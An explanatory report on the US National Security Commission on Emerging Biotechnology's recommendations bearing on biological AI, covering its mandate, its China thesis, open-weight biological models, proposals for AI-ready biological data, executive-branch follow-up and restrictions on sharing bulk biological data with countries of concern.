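# The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's recommendations on biological AI

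## What is the commission, and what is biological AI?

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is a temporary advisory body in the legislative branch of the United States government. Congress created it to study how engineering living things affects national security. Its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (April 2025), makes 49 recommendations. Most deal with factories, regulation, investment, military purchasing and the workforce. A smaller group bears on artificial intelligence for biology because it covers the data developers use to train such systems, the equipment that produces the data, and the government offices that would manage both.

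A biological AI model is an AI model trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences. The commission often calls it a "biological design tool". Some developers let anyone download their models, and people disagree about whether the government should have a say in that choice. The commission's recommendations have become part of this disagreement, although the commissioners set out to answer a question about competition with China.

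### Mandate, members and powers

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in Section 1091 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2022, one of the yearly laws that set US defense policy. The commission's stated purpose is to examine emerging biotechnology as it relates to the work of the Department of Defense and to make recommendations. Its list of subjects to review is much broader, and includes American competitiveness, foreign investment, the workforce, military risks, ethics, international standards, and ways for government, industry and universities to share data.

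That list does not include artificial intelligence. The nearest entries are data sharing, "digital biosecurity", and a catch-all for anything else the commission thinks relevant to national security. The Congressional Research Service, which is Congress's own research office, notes in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) that the commissioners still took up AI, first in papers from January 2024 and then in the final report. They came to the subject through defense and economic rivalry, which helps explain why they write about AI mostly as something the United States needs to be good at.

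The law creates twelve seats. The chairs and the senior minority members of the House and Senate armed services committees fill eight, each naming one member of their own chamber and one outsider. The party leaders of the two chambers fill the other four. Outsiders must be recognized experts in biotechnology, in its use by policymakers and military leaders, or in national security policy. Eleven people serve, according to NSCEB's own list, though the Congressional Research Service gives the number as twelve. Under the original law, any seat still empty at the appointment deadline was eliminated.

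Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, chairs the commission, and Michelle Rozo is the vice chair. Senator Alex Padilla and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna also serve, so the commission has two members of Congress from each party. The other six commissioners are Paul Arcangeli, a former staff director of the House Armed Services Committee; Angela Belcher of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Dawn Meyerriecks, a former senior technology official at the Central Intelligence Agency; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; Alexander Titus, who worked on biotechnology at the Pentagon; and Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon comptroller.

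Congress often creates advisory commissions like this one. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding a Congressional Advisory Commission* (2026) describes them as temporary entities that assist Congress with its work and report to it. When this commission's chair asks a federal agency for information, the head of the agency must supply it. Agencies may lend the commission staff, and the security offices of the House and Senate must speed up clearances for its personnel.

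The commission cannot pass a law, issue a regulation, fund a program or order an agency to adopt its advice. Congress did not give it subpoena power in Section 1091, so companies and universities talk to it only if they want to. The commission therefore relies on persuasion. Commissioners testify, as Rozo did before a Senate health care subcommittee in August 2026 (NSCEB, 2026), and the four who sit in Congress can introduce bills in their own names.

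The commission's authority ends on 31 December 2026. Congress had originally given it eighteen months after the final report, which came out on 8 April 2025, so it would have closed in early October 2026. A 2024 House bill, the *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act*, proposed the fixed December date instead, along with more time to finish the report. NSCEB (2026) confirmed the December date in its September 2026 newsletter. It also asked outside organizations to each choose one new thing to do for the cause in 2027, which suggests that it expects to close. On 15 October, about a week after the original term would have ended, the commission released a paper on fertilizer, as Bergeson (2026) reported in *NSCEB Publishes Paper on How Biotechnology Can Secure America's Fertilizer Supply*.

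### The final report and its thesis on China

The commissioners and their staff did the research between April 2023 and February 2025. They met and interviewed more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries, visited sites across the United States, and reviewed both classified and unclassified material. All the commissioners then reviewed the text and agreed to it. They also wrote a classified annex, which policymakers can read if they hold the right clearance and can show a need. Outside readers therefore cannot check everything the commissioners relied on. They also cannot tell from the number of interviews how much weight any of them carried.

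The commission's central claim is that China has treated biotechnology as a strategic priority for twenty years while the United States has left it to scattered agencies, and that the United States has about three years to respond. The commission proposes a two-track response to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down." The first track includes simpler regulation, better data, new manufacturing sites and at least $15 billion of federal money over five years. The second includes limits on investment, certain exports, purchases from Chinese suppliers and Chinese access to American biological data. The commission argues that the tracks depend on each other. Small American biotechnology firms often have to choose between doing business with China and going bankrupt, so closing off the Chinese market without opening others could ruin the companies the government means to protect.

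The commission's reasoning rests on a theory of how China gains control of an industry: Chinese firms buy or steal foreign technology, then expand production with state support until foreign customers depend on them and the government can threaten to cut off supply. The commission's main example is WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that manufactures drugs and drug ingredients for other companies. In a 2024 trade-group survey, 79 percent of US biopharmaceutical companies depended on it or on other contractors based in China for at least part of their manufacturing.

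In 2010, American researchers published 45 percent of the world's most-cited papers in synthetic biology, the branch of biotechnology that designs new biological parts and systems, and Chinese researchers published 13 percent. By 2023, the American share had fallen to 7 percent and the Chinese share had risen to 60 percent. Over roughly the same period, the share of clinical trials started by companies headquartered in China rose from 3 percent to 28 percent.

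These numbers are good evidence of very fast Chinese growth but weaker evidence that the United States has lost its lead, since citations measure papers rather than products, and depending on a contractor is different from being worse at research. The commissioners are not quite consistent about the lead. Young and Rozo's opening letter describes the country as "falling behind in key areas", while the first chapter of recommendations says it holds the global lead "for now". Both can be true if the United States has lost ground in particular fields but still leads overall. The commission's further warning that a country which falls behind may never recover is a forecast, and it relies heavily on a comparison with semiconductors, where the United States acted late and at great expense. The program is not purely about rivalry, since one of the commissioners' four principles is to work with other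 countries on safety standards, "including China where prudent".

The 49 recommendations fall under six headings, which the commission calls pillars:

1. Prioritize biotechnology at the national level (3 recommendations)
2. Mobilize the private sector to get US products to scale (13)
3. Maximize the benefits of biotechnology for defense (10)
4. Out-innovate strategic competitors (9)
5. Build the biotechnology workforce of the future (7)
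6. Mobilize the collective strengths of allies and partners (7)

Most of what matters for AI is in the fourth pillar, though the proposal on export controls is in the third.

Every recommendation begins with "Congress must" or "Congress should". The commissioners use "must" for the 18 they present as top priorities in the executive summary, and "should" for the other 31. Neither word is legally binding. Both introduce serious proposals, but the commissioners consider those with "must" more urgent.

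The commission's recommendations on AI differ in strength. It says Congress "must" authorize the Web of Biological Data, a single point of entry for researchers who want high-quality data, and "should" authorize the standards that would make American biological data ready for AI models. Its wording is weaker still on country-wide export controls, which it says Congress "should" direct the Department of Commerce to "consider."

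The commission has reposted its final report since 2025. The July 2026 copy still bears the original date, and its thesis and funding request match the September 2025 copy word for word. The July copy also still gives the commission's old eighteen-month term, which the December date has replaced.

### What goes into a biological AI model, and what comes out

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it does its work in the cell by folding into a particular shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids quickly, but finding the shape by experiment is slow. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the shape from that order. NSCEB explains it more fully than any other model. The commissioners stress that AlphaFold's ability came from the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive where scientists had for decades deposited measured protein shapes, mostly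 worked out one at a time. The archive has strict rules about how contributors describe each entry, and DeepMind's researchers could train a model on it because other people had kept it in good order.

In June 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the drug company Recursion released Boltz-2, a more recent protein model. A user gives it the amino acid sequence of a protein and a chemical formula showing how the atoms of a small molecule, such as a candidate drug, are connected. The model predicts the position of each atom in both and estimates how tightly the molecule will stick to the protein. A chemist can use those estimates to rank thousands of candidates before making any of them.

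Genome models work on DNA. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released one called Evo 2 with several partners in February 2025, after training it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. Evo 2 takes a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long and outputs a probability for each of the four letters that could come next. Two useful abilities follow from these predictions.

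A model that predicts the next letter of DNA can be used to score sequences and to write new ones. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual letters gives a probability for a whole sequence. If changing one letter makes that probability drop sharply, the change is of a kind that rarely persists through evolution and may well cause disease. To write DNA, a user has the model pick a next letter, add it to the sequence, and repeat until there is a stretch that no organism has ever had. The new DNA may not work in a cell, so someone has to make it and test it.

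A model's training data affects what it can do. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

General chatbots learn mostly from human writing and computer code, and they answer in ordinary language, so a person with no training can ask one a question and understand the reply. Boltz-2 instead returns coordinates and scores, which are useful only to someone who already knows what to ask for and what to do with the result. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Kennedy School, also separates the two. Its chapter on prevention covers the biological risks of general-purpose models in one part and the governance of biological AI tools in another. The separation is less clear in practice, because a chatbot that can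 operate software can run a biological model for a user and explain the output, which removes some of the need for expertise.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

Both kinds of system store what they have learned as numbers called weights. At the start of training, the weights are close to random and the predictions are useless. The training program gives the model a piece of data with something missing, compares the model's prediction with the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a huge number of repetitions, the program saves the weights to a file. Anyone who has that file and the code that goes with it, which is usually short, has the model.

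Developers often measure a model's size by its number of weights, or parameters, but this is a rough measure and a poor guide to how well the model predicts. One of the commissioners' examples of Chinese strength in AI for biology is BioMap, a company founded by Baidu's chief executive. BioMap announced a life science model with more than 100 billion parameters, which it calls the largest of its kind.

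The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, it takes up about 80 gigabytes, less than many phones can hold. Evo 2 and Boltz-2 are both open-weight models, meaning that anyone may download their weights. After that, the developer has very little control. It can delete the original, change the license for later versions or publish a warning, but the copies run on other people's machines without contacting the developer. A court could order a known user to delete a copy, but it could not find every copy held by unknown users.

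People who have the weights can also change them. Users can improve a model for a special purpose by training it further on a small set of new data, which is one of the main reasons scientists value open release. Someone could use the same procedure to try to teach a genome model about the viruses its developers left out. Having the weights is only one step toward doing harm, because running the largest models takes expensive computers, and turning a design into a living organism takes a laboratory and skilled people.

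A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers handles every request, so it can refuse some, record the rest, and withdraw the model if a danger is discovered. Managed access is a middle option, in which the developer lets vetted users work with a model under conditions. How much control the developer keeps depends on what those users receive. If they submit sequences and get back predictions, the developer can still cut them off, but if they get the weights, it relies on every user to keep the file safe.

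## What does it mean to treat biological data as a strategic resource?

Before anyone can train a biological AI model, laboratories have to take measurements, describe them in a way that outsiders can understand, and store them where developers can find them. The commissioners think the United States does this poorly. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, a section of the final report, compares biological data to the internet text used to train chatbots and argues that the country holds huge amounts of biological data in forms that developers cannot easily use.

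The phrase "strategic resource" covers two policies. The commission wants to give American researchers more and better data (recommendations 4.1a to 4.1d). It also wants to stop China from obtaining bulk and sensitive data from the United States.

Much of the diagnosis comes from *Leveraging Biological Data*, which the commission's staff published in July 2024. They found American databases scattered among the National Institutes of Health (NIH), universities and nonprofit organizations, with no long-term storage for some of the data. They also found no consistent rules for metadata, which describes the organism and tissue a sample came from, how the laboratory prepared it, and which machine produced the file. If a group labels sequences from a lung tumor only as "cancer", other lung cancer researchers may never find them. The staff also complained that database owners write their own license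 terms, and that some forbid users to alter or re-share data even when nobody's privacy is at stake. The commissioners took up storage and metadata in 2025, but none of their four recommendations proposes a common license.

Appendix H of the final report gives a price for each of the four:

| Recommendation | Agency | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1a Web of Biological Data | Department of Energy | $700 million |
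| 4.1b Standards for AI-ready data | National Institute of Standards and Technology | $890 million |
| 4.1c Sequencing Public Lands Initiative | Department of the Interior | $355 million |
| 4.1d Network of cloud labs | National Science Foundation | $80 million |

Together they come to about $2 billion, or 13 percent of the commission's whole request.

### The Web of Biological Data

The Web of Biological Data (WOBD) would give researchers a single point of entry, store new datasets, and offer software for analyzing them. The commissioners say existing archives do not already do this job. They call the NIH's National Center for Biotechnology Information one of the most comprehensive genomic databases in the world, but its holdings are spread across separate databases that were not designed to be used together. They also praise the Joint Genome Institute at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory,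 but its microbial program covers only a small part of biology.

Under the proposal, the Department of Energy would pick one of its national laboratories to manage the WOBD. For the first two years, that laboratory would work with existing datasets, stress-test the system with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and develop ways for different databases to work together. After the department reported to Congress on its progress, the laboratory would start connecting all existing federally funded biological data, and then as many other sources as possible. Even if Congress had acted the day the final report came out, this large-scale linking would not have begun before 2027.

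A single entry point need not mean that everyone can see everything. The commissioners want safeguards in proportion to the sensitivity of the data, and would leave most decisions to the managers case by case. They do offer three distinctions as a start:

- *Molecular and functional data.* Molecular data describe what a biological system is, such as a DNA sequence or a protein's shape. Functional data describe what it does, such as how much of an enzyme it makes. The security concerns are similar, but the commissioners want special care with functional data that give key insights into biology.
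- *Human and non-human data.* Most non-human data are already in open databases. Some could still need protection because a company or farm owns them, as with manufacturing conditions or crop yields.
- *Health data and other human data.* Particular laws govern health data, which usually need controlled access. Data about location or demographics could be more open, unless someone could use them to identify a person.

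Rules based on the type of data can miss risks that arise only when records are combined. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026), a policy fellow at the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, generally supports the WOBD but warns of these risks. Someone might identify a patient by matching several anonymous datasets, or piece together dangerous features of a disease agent. A central system without graded access would also give thieves a single target.

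Judd proposes leaving each dataset with the agency that owns it and connecting the datasets through a shared interface. Researchers would analyze sensitive data where it is stored instead of downloading it. The NIH already works this way in its All of Us program, which has enrolled more than 750,000 people. Anyone who accepts the terms online can see aggregate figures, but only trained researchers whose institution the program has verified can access individual records, which they must analyze on the program's own platform. Judd also proposes a common data-use agreement, which the commission left out, and suggests Lawrence Berkeley as the lead laboratory.

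Access without downloads could be awkward for model developers. Training a large model means passing through the whole dataset many times, so the platform itself would need a lot of computing power. That is one argument for putting a national laboratory in charge, since several run supercomputers.

### What makes data ready for AI

The commissioners admit that "AI-ready" is hard to define because there are so many kinds of biological data. They would have NIST write the full definition with scientists and companies, but they set six minimum conditions. AI-ready biological data would have to:

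1. be compatible with the WOBD;
2. be accessible through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program requests data from another, within one year of collection;
3. include machine-readable metadata, so that others can reuse them;
4. allow normalization, or adjustment to a common scale, so that users can combine them with other datasets;
5. include all controls and outputs;
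6. be available in raw, unprocessed form.

The last two require more of laboratories than they might seem to. Controls are comparison measurements, for example on untreated samples, and without them a developer cannot tell a real effect from an equipment fault. "All outputs" would presumably include failed experiments, which scientists tend to leave out of their papers. Raw files matter because two laboratories often process their measurements with different software, and a model trained on the processed versions may learn differences between the programs instead of the organisms. A developer with the raw files can process both sets the same way. However, raw files can be very large, and storing them costs money.

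The one-year limit is likely to be unpopular because it runs from collection rather than publication. A group that takes three years to write up a project would have to make its data accessible long before publishing its paper. Access controls could reduce this problem, since "accessible" need not mean public, but the commissioners do not explain how such controls would work with the deadline.

Under the commission's plan, NIST would spend two years defining AI-ready data and checking that the definition did not overburden researchers before the requirements took effect. Over the next three years, it would hire dedicated staff, provide data management resources, finish cybersecurity frameworks and put the requirements into force with the agencies that fund research.

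NIST would help amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, to cover large biological datasets. NIST would decide what counts as large, and agencies could grant exemptions case by case. The amendment would bind contractors directly, but most federally funded university research runs on grants, which the regulation doesn't govern. The standards would therefore apply to universities mainly through whatever terms funding agencies attached to their grants.

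Appendix C of the commission's final report proposes a broader role for NIST than the recommendation itself does. NIST would become a hub for biotechnology standards in general, including those for manufacturing processes and facilities, measuring instruments, biosafety and biosecurity, and would maintain a shared vocabulary. The appendix proposes $20 million in each of the first two years, while NIST surveys existing standards, and $200 million in each of the next three. That adds up to $640 million, but Appendix H lists $890 million for the same recommendation, and neither appendix explains the $250 million difference.

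It is also a little odd that the commission treats the WOBD as more urgent than the standards, since every dataset in the WOBD would have to meet a standard. If Congress passed only the WOBD recommendation, the Department of Energy would have to write its own standards or open the WOBD with very little data.

### New data from parks and robots

The WOBD and the NIST standards would mostly improve the use of data scientists collect anyway. The other two recommendations would pay for new data. The commissioners see the greatest need in non-human biology, and note that American natural history collections hold 800 million to a billion specimens that researchers have mostly not used.

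The Sequencing Public Lands Initiative would read the genomes of animals, plants, fungi and bacteria on federal land. It would begin with five national parks, which the Department of the Interior would choose by competition. Each park would need an inventory of its known species, a plan for collecting and sequencing samples, research questions particular to its landscape, and an education program with local public universities. During this two-year phase, a new office at the department would decide who should collect samples and how to do it safely. Twenty more parks would follow, and the last phase would add land managed by the Bureau of Land Management, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Forest Service. The commission sets no dates for the later phases.

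Sequences from unusual places could be valuable for training genome models because they add variety. Microbes in Yellowstone's hot springs, one of the commission's examples, survive conditions that would kill most organisms, and their DNA encodes adaptations that may be absent from data on ordinary bacteria. But a genome alone does not show what the organism can do. Unless the collectors also recorded temperature, acidity and the organism's behavior, the initiative would mainly add molecular data, the kind biologists already produce most cheaply.

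Cloud labs could supply more functional data. In these automated laboratories, researchers remotely program robots that handle samples and run instruments. A few companies already operate cloud labs, but many scientists can't afford to use them. The National Science Foundation (NSF) would first survey existing facilities and write a plan. It would then award grants for at least two new cloud labs, followed by at least three more, and link new and existing facilities into a network. Robots can repeat a measurement thousands of times in the same way and log every step, so their data would need much less cleaning. This recommendation would cost $80 million, by far the least of the four.

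### One dataset, before and after

Suppose a university laboratory uses a federal grant to collect bacteria from soil, sequence their DNA, and measure how fast an enzyme works at different temperatures. Today the laboratory would probably deposit the sequences in GenBank, the NIH's public archive of genetic sequences. It might publish the enzyme measurements in a spreadsheet attached to a journal article, with column names that other researchers might not understand. It might never share its results for the versions of the enzyme that did not work.

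The grant most likely obliges the group to share its data. But in *The Future of Science* (2025), the commission's staff wrote that agencies rarely enforce such conditions and that the government lacks a repository for the data. (GenBank shows that this is too sweeping for DNA sequences, though it fits the enzyme measurements well enough.)

A company now wants to train a model that designs heat-resistant enzymes. Its engineers have to search for datasets by hand, clean and merge them, and check whether the terms of use allow a commercial product. If the spreadsheet does not give the units, somebody has to write to the laboratory, where the student may no longer work. Judd describes a researcher studying microbe diversity who must work through ten or more databases, each with its own formats, waiting times and approval bodies. The commissioners write that answering a single question can take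 months, if the data exist at all.

Under the proposals, different people would do the work, and they would start earlier. If the dataset was above NIST's size threshold, the grant would require the data to be AI-ready. The laboratory would record units, temperatures, strains and controls in NIST's format during the experiment, keep the raw files and the failures, and make everything accessible within a year. Its funding agency would connect the dataset to the WOBD. The company's engineers would search once and find the enzyme measurements beside similar ones from other laboratories. They could probably access the measurements freely because the data come from soil bacteria, though a business partner's manufacturing conditions in the same dataset might stay closed. The engineers would then download the data through the API and start training their model.

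That would save the engineers a great deal of time, though it would take the laboratory some extra work. Two groups may still measure the same enzyme in ways that can't be converted to a common scale, and good metadata would only make the mismatch visible. The WOBD is also supposed to connect older datasets, which would often lack information that nobody recorded at the time. The four recommendations set conditions on the data and on access to them, but not on how the company releases the model it has trained.

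### Do data limit biological AI?

The commission's case for this spending depends on the claim that a shortage of usable data holds biological AI back. That could mean that nobody has made the right measurements, or that scientists have made them but developers cannot use the results. The proposals involving parks and robots address the first problem, while the WOBD and the standards address the second.

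AlphaFold's reliance on the Protein Data Bank is the best evidence for the general claim, but it is a single, favorable case, because the archive held exactly the kind of data the question required. DeepMind's researchers needed new methods as well as the data. For many other questions, no such archive exists. In Appendix D of the final report, the commissioners note that scientists still cannot reliably predict what a given protein will do, even though proteins are among the best-studied things in biology.

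Evo 2's developers assembled their training data from scattered databases, without a national entry point or a federal definition of "AI-ready." The work was surely tedious, but it was possible, so better organization may mostly save time for DNA sequences. It probably matters more for measurements of function, where formats vary more and no archive has GenBank's reach.

Officials and advocates have repeated the commission's diagnosis in 2026. Chris Kinsinger, who oversees data resources at the NIH, said in September that the pace of biomedical research would depend on joining up separate data collections, not on AI alone (MeriTalk). The NIH is trying to harmonize 12 petabytes (12 million gigabytes) of biomedical data that different institutes collected under different standards, according to HealthTech's *How NIH Is Translating 70 Years of Health Data* (2026). *AI-Ready Biodata Is America's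 Next Strategic Infrastructure* (Holko, Wilbanks and Howell, 2026) calls the country's biological data fragmented, underfunded and insecure. The paper is not entirely independent of the commission, since Michelle Holko appears on the commission's staff list.

Judd offers a more concrete comparison with the UK Biobank, which linked genomes, health records, physical measurements and medical images from 500,000 people under one set of access rules. Researchers have published more than 18,000 papers using it. That number is impressive, but it does not measure how well AI models perform. The Biobank's organizers also planned their collection as a single project, while the WOBD would have to join datasets that thousands of groups designed for their own purposes, which is harder and may yield less.

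A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once on existing data and once on a larger or better-organized set, and compare the predictions with new laboratory measurements. Neither the commissioners nor Judd reports such an experiment. Better data would plausibly improve biological AI and would likely save researchers time. It is still a guess how much improvement $2 billion would buy and how best to divide the money between organizing old data and producing new data.

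### What the executive branch has taken up

Judd noted in May 2026 that no law had created the WOBD, and a bill to have NIST write the standards had only reached the Senate in March. But federal agencies can do much without new laws, and they have acted on all four subjects, though much more on some than on others.

The White House's AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, three months after the commission's final report, and overlaps with much of its section on data. According to Hujber's summary for the State Science and Technology Institute, the plan recommends automated cloud labs and a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands, which would provide data for training biological models. It also suggests requiring federally funded researchers to disclose the datasets they use, unless these are proprietary or sensitive. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025)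 reports a proposal for an interagency committee to recommend minimum quality standards for biological and other scientific data used in AI training. All of these were recommendations to agencies, and the plan did not fund them.

Funding came with the Genesis Mission, a national program on AI for science that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. In July 2026 officials announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That total covers projects as varied as nuclear weapons parts and telescopes, so it isn't comparable to the commission's $2 billion.

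The part of the mission most similar to the WOBD is the American Science and Security Platform. The commission's preferred department, the Department of Energy, is in charge of this shared platform and is to use it to connect researchers with data, computers and AI tools. One of the mission's challenges, "Predicting Living Systems", would have five departments and agencies combine the nation's biological datasets with AI models and automated laboratories. But the White House announcement does not mention the WOBD, promise a single entry point for biological data, or require datasets to meet a common standard. *Bio Genesis Mission*, which describes NIH's contribution, sets a goal of doubling the pace of biomedical innovation within five to ten years, and says the agency is still building the infrastructure, partnerships and rules.

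The commission's recommendation on cloud labs has progressed furthest. NSF first planned up to six awards of at most $5 million a year for four years, or at most $120 million in total. In July 2026 it announced $380 million for 20 teams over four years. The Astera Institute, a philanthropy that wants the teams to publish their data quickly and in AI-ready form, is adding more than $20 million. NSF says the program directly implements a commission recommendation and a priority of the AI Action Plan. The commission asked for at least five sites, and NSF is funding four times that number with almost five times the money the commission requested, though the laboratories also work on chemistry, metals and electronics. The teams have yet to build the national network.

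NSF is also providing $83 million for six data centers and services projects and holding a $100 million competition to develop datasets for AI, Skinner reported for the State Science and Technology Institute. Applicants had until 4 November 2026, so any datasets from the competition are still to come.

NSF's *WOBD* describes a prototype of the same name, already online, built on the agency's Open Knowledge Network, a collection of linked databases. The prototype gathers descriptions of datasets from dozens of repositories and makes them searchable, while the data stay with their owners. Users can fill in a template, for instance to trace links between drugs and diseases, or ask an AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to turn an ordinary question into a search. The developers have tried it on gene activity in diabetic kidney disease, the effects of long-lasting industrial chemicals known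 as PFAS, and the search for species that might make useful plant compounds called terpenes.

The prototype's name and part of its idea come from the commission. It could help the enzyme company find the soil laboratory's measurements if a repository had listed them, but it would not supply missing units or data from failed experiments. NSF's description doesn't include graded access for sensitive data or a rule that every dataset must meet a standard. The prototype also comes from NSF rather than from a national laboratory with a $700 million budget.

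Standards for biological data have been developed one type of measurement at a time. *Biotechnology Update* (Beers, 2026), a June presentation on NIST's work, gives the example of flow cytometry, which measures individual cells as they pass through a machine at high speed. Different instruments report the same cells on different scales, so NIST led a study with 17 organizations and 42 instrument models to produce benchmark measurements. The study yielded 1,900 quality-checked, AI-ready files. NIST has also released a reference sample of gut microbes, with a matching genome database, and detailed public data on a cancer genome. This work is careful and useful, but it suggests that a standard for all biological data might take a long time, and the presentation mentions no such standard.

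The public lands proposal has made the least visible progress. In July 2026, the Department of the Interior's *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported about $110 million in department spending on data and research for the mission over two years, across water, minerals, energy and biology. The department offered genetic, ecological and biodiversity data but named no program to sequence life on its lands, which both the commission and the AI Action Plan had recommended.

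## Which biological data would be kept from China, and which would not?

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's data proposals would make American biological data easier to find, combine and download, which would also benefit foreign developers if they could access it. The commission therefore says in recommendation 4.2a that Congress "must" oversee the existing rules on data transfers, and add new powers where warranted, so that China cannot obtain bulk and sensitive biological data from the United States.

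The commissioners worry that the Chinese government could use biological data to link Americans to their genetic information, track which health problems they are prone to, or learn about their ancestry. They also worry that, with good data and advanced AI, scientists backed by the People's Liberation Army might find new ways to use biotechnology in war or to enhance human performance. Data could be useful for such research even if nobody could trace the records to individual people. Yet the commission defines sensitive biological data only by whether someone could use it to identify an individual or a group. Its examples are human genomes, other large-scale measurements of human molecules, and biometric data.

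Under the recommendation, Congress would hold hearings to ask officials from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission how well an existing executive order and a 2024 law on data brokers protect biological data. The recommendation does not ban anything itself. The commissioners consider the executive order a weak foundation because a later president can revoke it and opponents can challenge it in court. They also want to know whether the order and the law together strike the right balance between national security and the needs of universities and companies.

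### The Justice Department's rule

In February 2024, President Biden signed Executive Order 14117, which directed the attorney general to restrict deals that would give certain countries access to large amounts of Americans' personal data. The resulting regulation, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), took effect on 8 April 2025. On its *Data Security* page, the department describes the program as "effectively export controls".

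The rule applies to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to "covered persons". These include companies based in one of the six countries, foreign companies at least half owned by covered persons or by the countries, their employees abroad, and anyone who lives mainly in one of the countries. The department can add others by name. Citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person. A Chinese scientist living in Boston is covered only if the department designates her, while one living in Paris is also covered if she works for the Chinese government or a covered company.

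An American company has to follow the rule once the data it shares with the same foreign party over twelve months pass a certain size:

- *Human genomic data:* more than 100 Americans.
- *Three other kinds of human molecular data:* more than 1,000 Americans. These are epigenomic data (chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering the DNA), proteomic data (proteins) and transcriptomic data (the RNA that cells copy from DNA).
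- *Biometric identifiers:* more than 1,000 Americans.
- *Personal health data:* more than 10,000 Americans.

The department groups genomic data with the three other molecular types as "human 'omic data" and treats them more strictly than the rest. A company with bulk health records may hire a Chinese contractor to process them if it follows federal security requirements. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited human 'omic data and human biospecimen transactions* (2025) bans every covered deal that would give access to bulk 'omic data, or to blood and tissue from which someone could derive them, unless an exemption or a license applies.

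The restrictions apply even when names are removed from the records. Some commenters on the draft had argued that researchers already protect genetic data by removing identities. The department replied that countries with large datasets and better technology can increasingly work out who the people are. It added that, even without identifying anyone, an adversary could use the data to train AI systems that support its military or undermine the American bioeconomy. The department shares both of the commission's worries, but its categories cover only data about human beings.

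### Exemptions for research

The rule covers sales, licenses and other commercial deals, including vendor, employment and investment agreements. Scientists who work together without such a deal can mostly continue. In one of the department's examples, an American researcher and a colleague in a country of concern exchange bulk 'omic data for months while drafting a paper. The rule does not apply because neither pays the other. In another, a university in a country of concern gives the American a grant and requires the data in return, which the department treats as a prohibited sale.

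Other exemptions cover some clinical trials, international influenza surveillance, and data that regulators need to approve drugs. Work is also exempt to the extent that a federal grant covers it. If a grant requires a university to put human genomes in an online database, the university may give access to Chinese users who pay a small fee. A grant that only pays for laboratory equipment would not exempt the university from the restrictions on sending the genomes to a Chinese laboratory for analysis.

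The department had some evidence that the rule would not disrupt much science. In November 2024 the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research center that advises the government, surveyed and interviewed people the rule might affect. It found that few American researchers worked with countries of concern, and that none of the collaborations it examined involved sharing data in a way the rule would cover. It identified only one active American clinical trial that had more than 100 participants, collected 'omic data and had a site in China. The department acknowledged that the study was limited. If the study is right, the rule stops little that scientists were doing, so most of its effect would have to come from commercial deals.

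The exemption for federal grants leaves funding agencies to set their own conditions. The NIH bars institutions in countries of concern from its controlled-access repositories, where users must apply for permission to see the data. In December 2025, it proposed that everyone doing NIH-supported research protect the kinds of human data covered by the Justice Department's rule, along with images of the face or head and individual records from clinical trials (NIH, 2025). Under the proposal, scientists could share these data openly only in limited cases, for example if participants had explicitly agreed and a review found very low risk. The public had until 18 March 2026 to comment.

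The NIH draft would close much of the gap for unpaid sharing, at least in research the agency supports. It explicitly excludes non-human data and would remove non-human genomes from the agency's genomic data sharing policy, although a more general data sharing policy would still apply to them.

### The data broker law and enforcement in 2026

The second instrument is the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 (PADFA). It bars data brokers from providing identifiable sensitive data, including genetic data, to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to entities those countries control. Data brokers are companies that trade in information they did not collect directly from the people it describes. The act took effect in June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *FTC issues warning letters on transfers of sensitive US personal data*, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)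 enforces it. A president could revoke the executive order but not this act, because Congress passed it.

The law is aimed at sales like those in a Duke University study. According to Lawfare, the researchers posed as international buyers and bought information on nearly 30,000 members of the armed forces for 12 to 32 cents a record. The files included home addresses, health conditions and financial details, and selling them was legal.

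In February 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 13 data brokers. It did not name the companies. It was concerned that their products revealed who served in the armed forces, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia* (2026). The FTC urged the brokers to review their practices thoroughly and reminded them that the law also protects genetic and health data, according to Orrick's *FTC warns data brokers of possible violations* (2026). The letters were a sign that the FTC was paying attention, but the concern that prompted them had little to do with biology.

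The Justice Department phased in its own rule, adding requirements for audits, annual reports and checks on business partners in October 2025. The law firm White & Case (2026) wrote in August 2026 that every part was in force. A month earlier, Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *The Approaching Audit and Certification Deadlines Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule*, advised companies to prepare for the next deadlines. The executive order has therefore lasted so far, although the commissioners feared it might not, and their legal point still holds.

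### Biotechnology data as critical infrastructure

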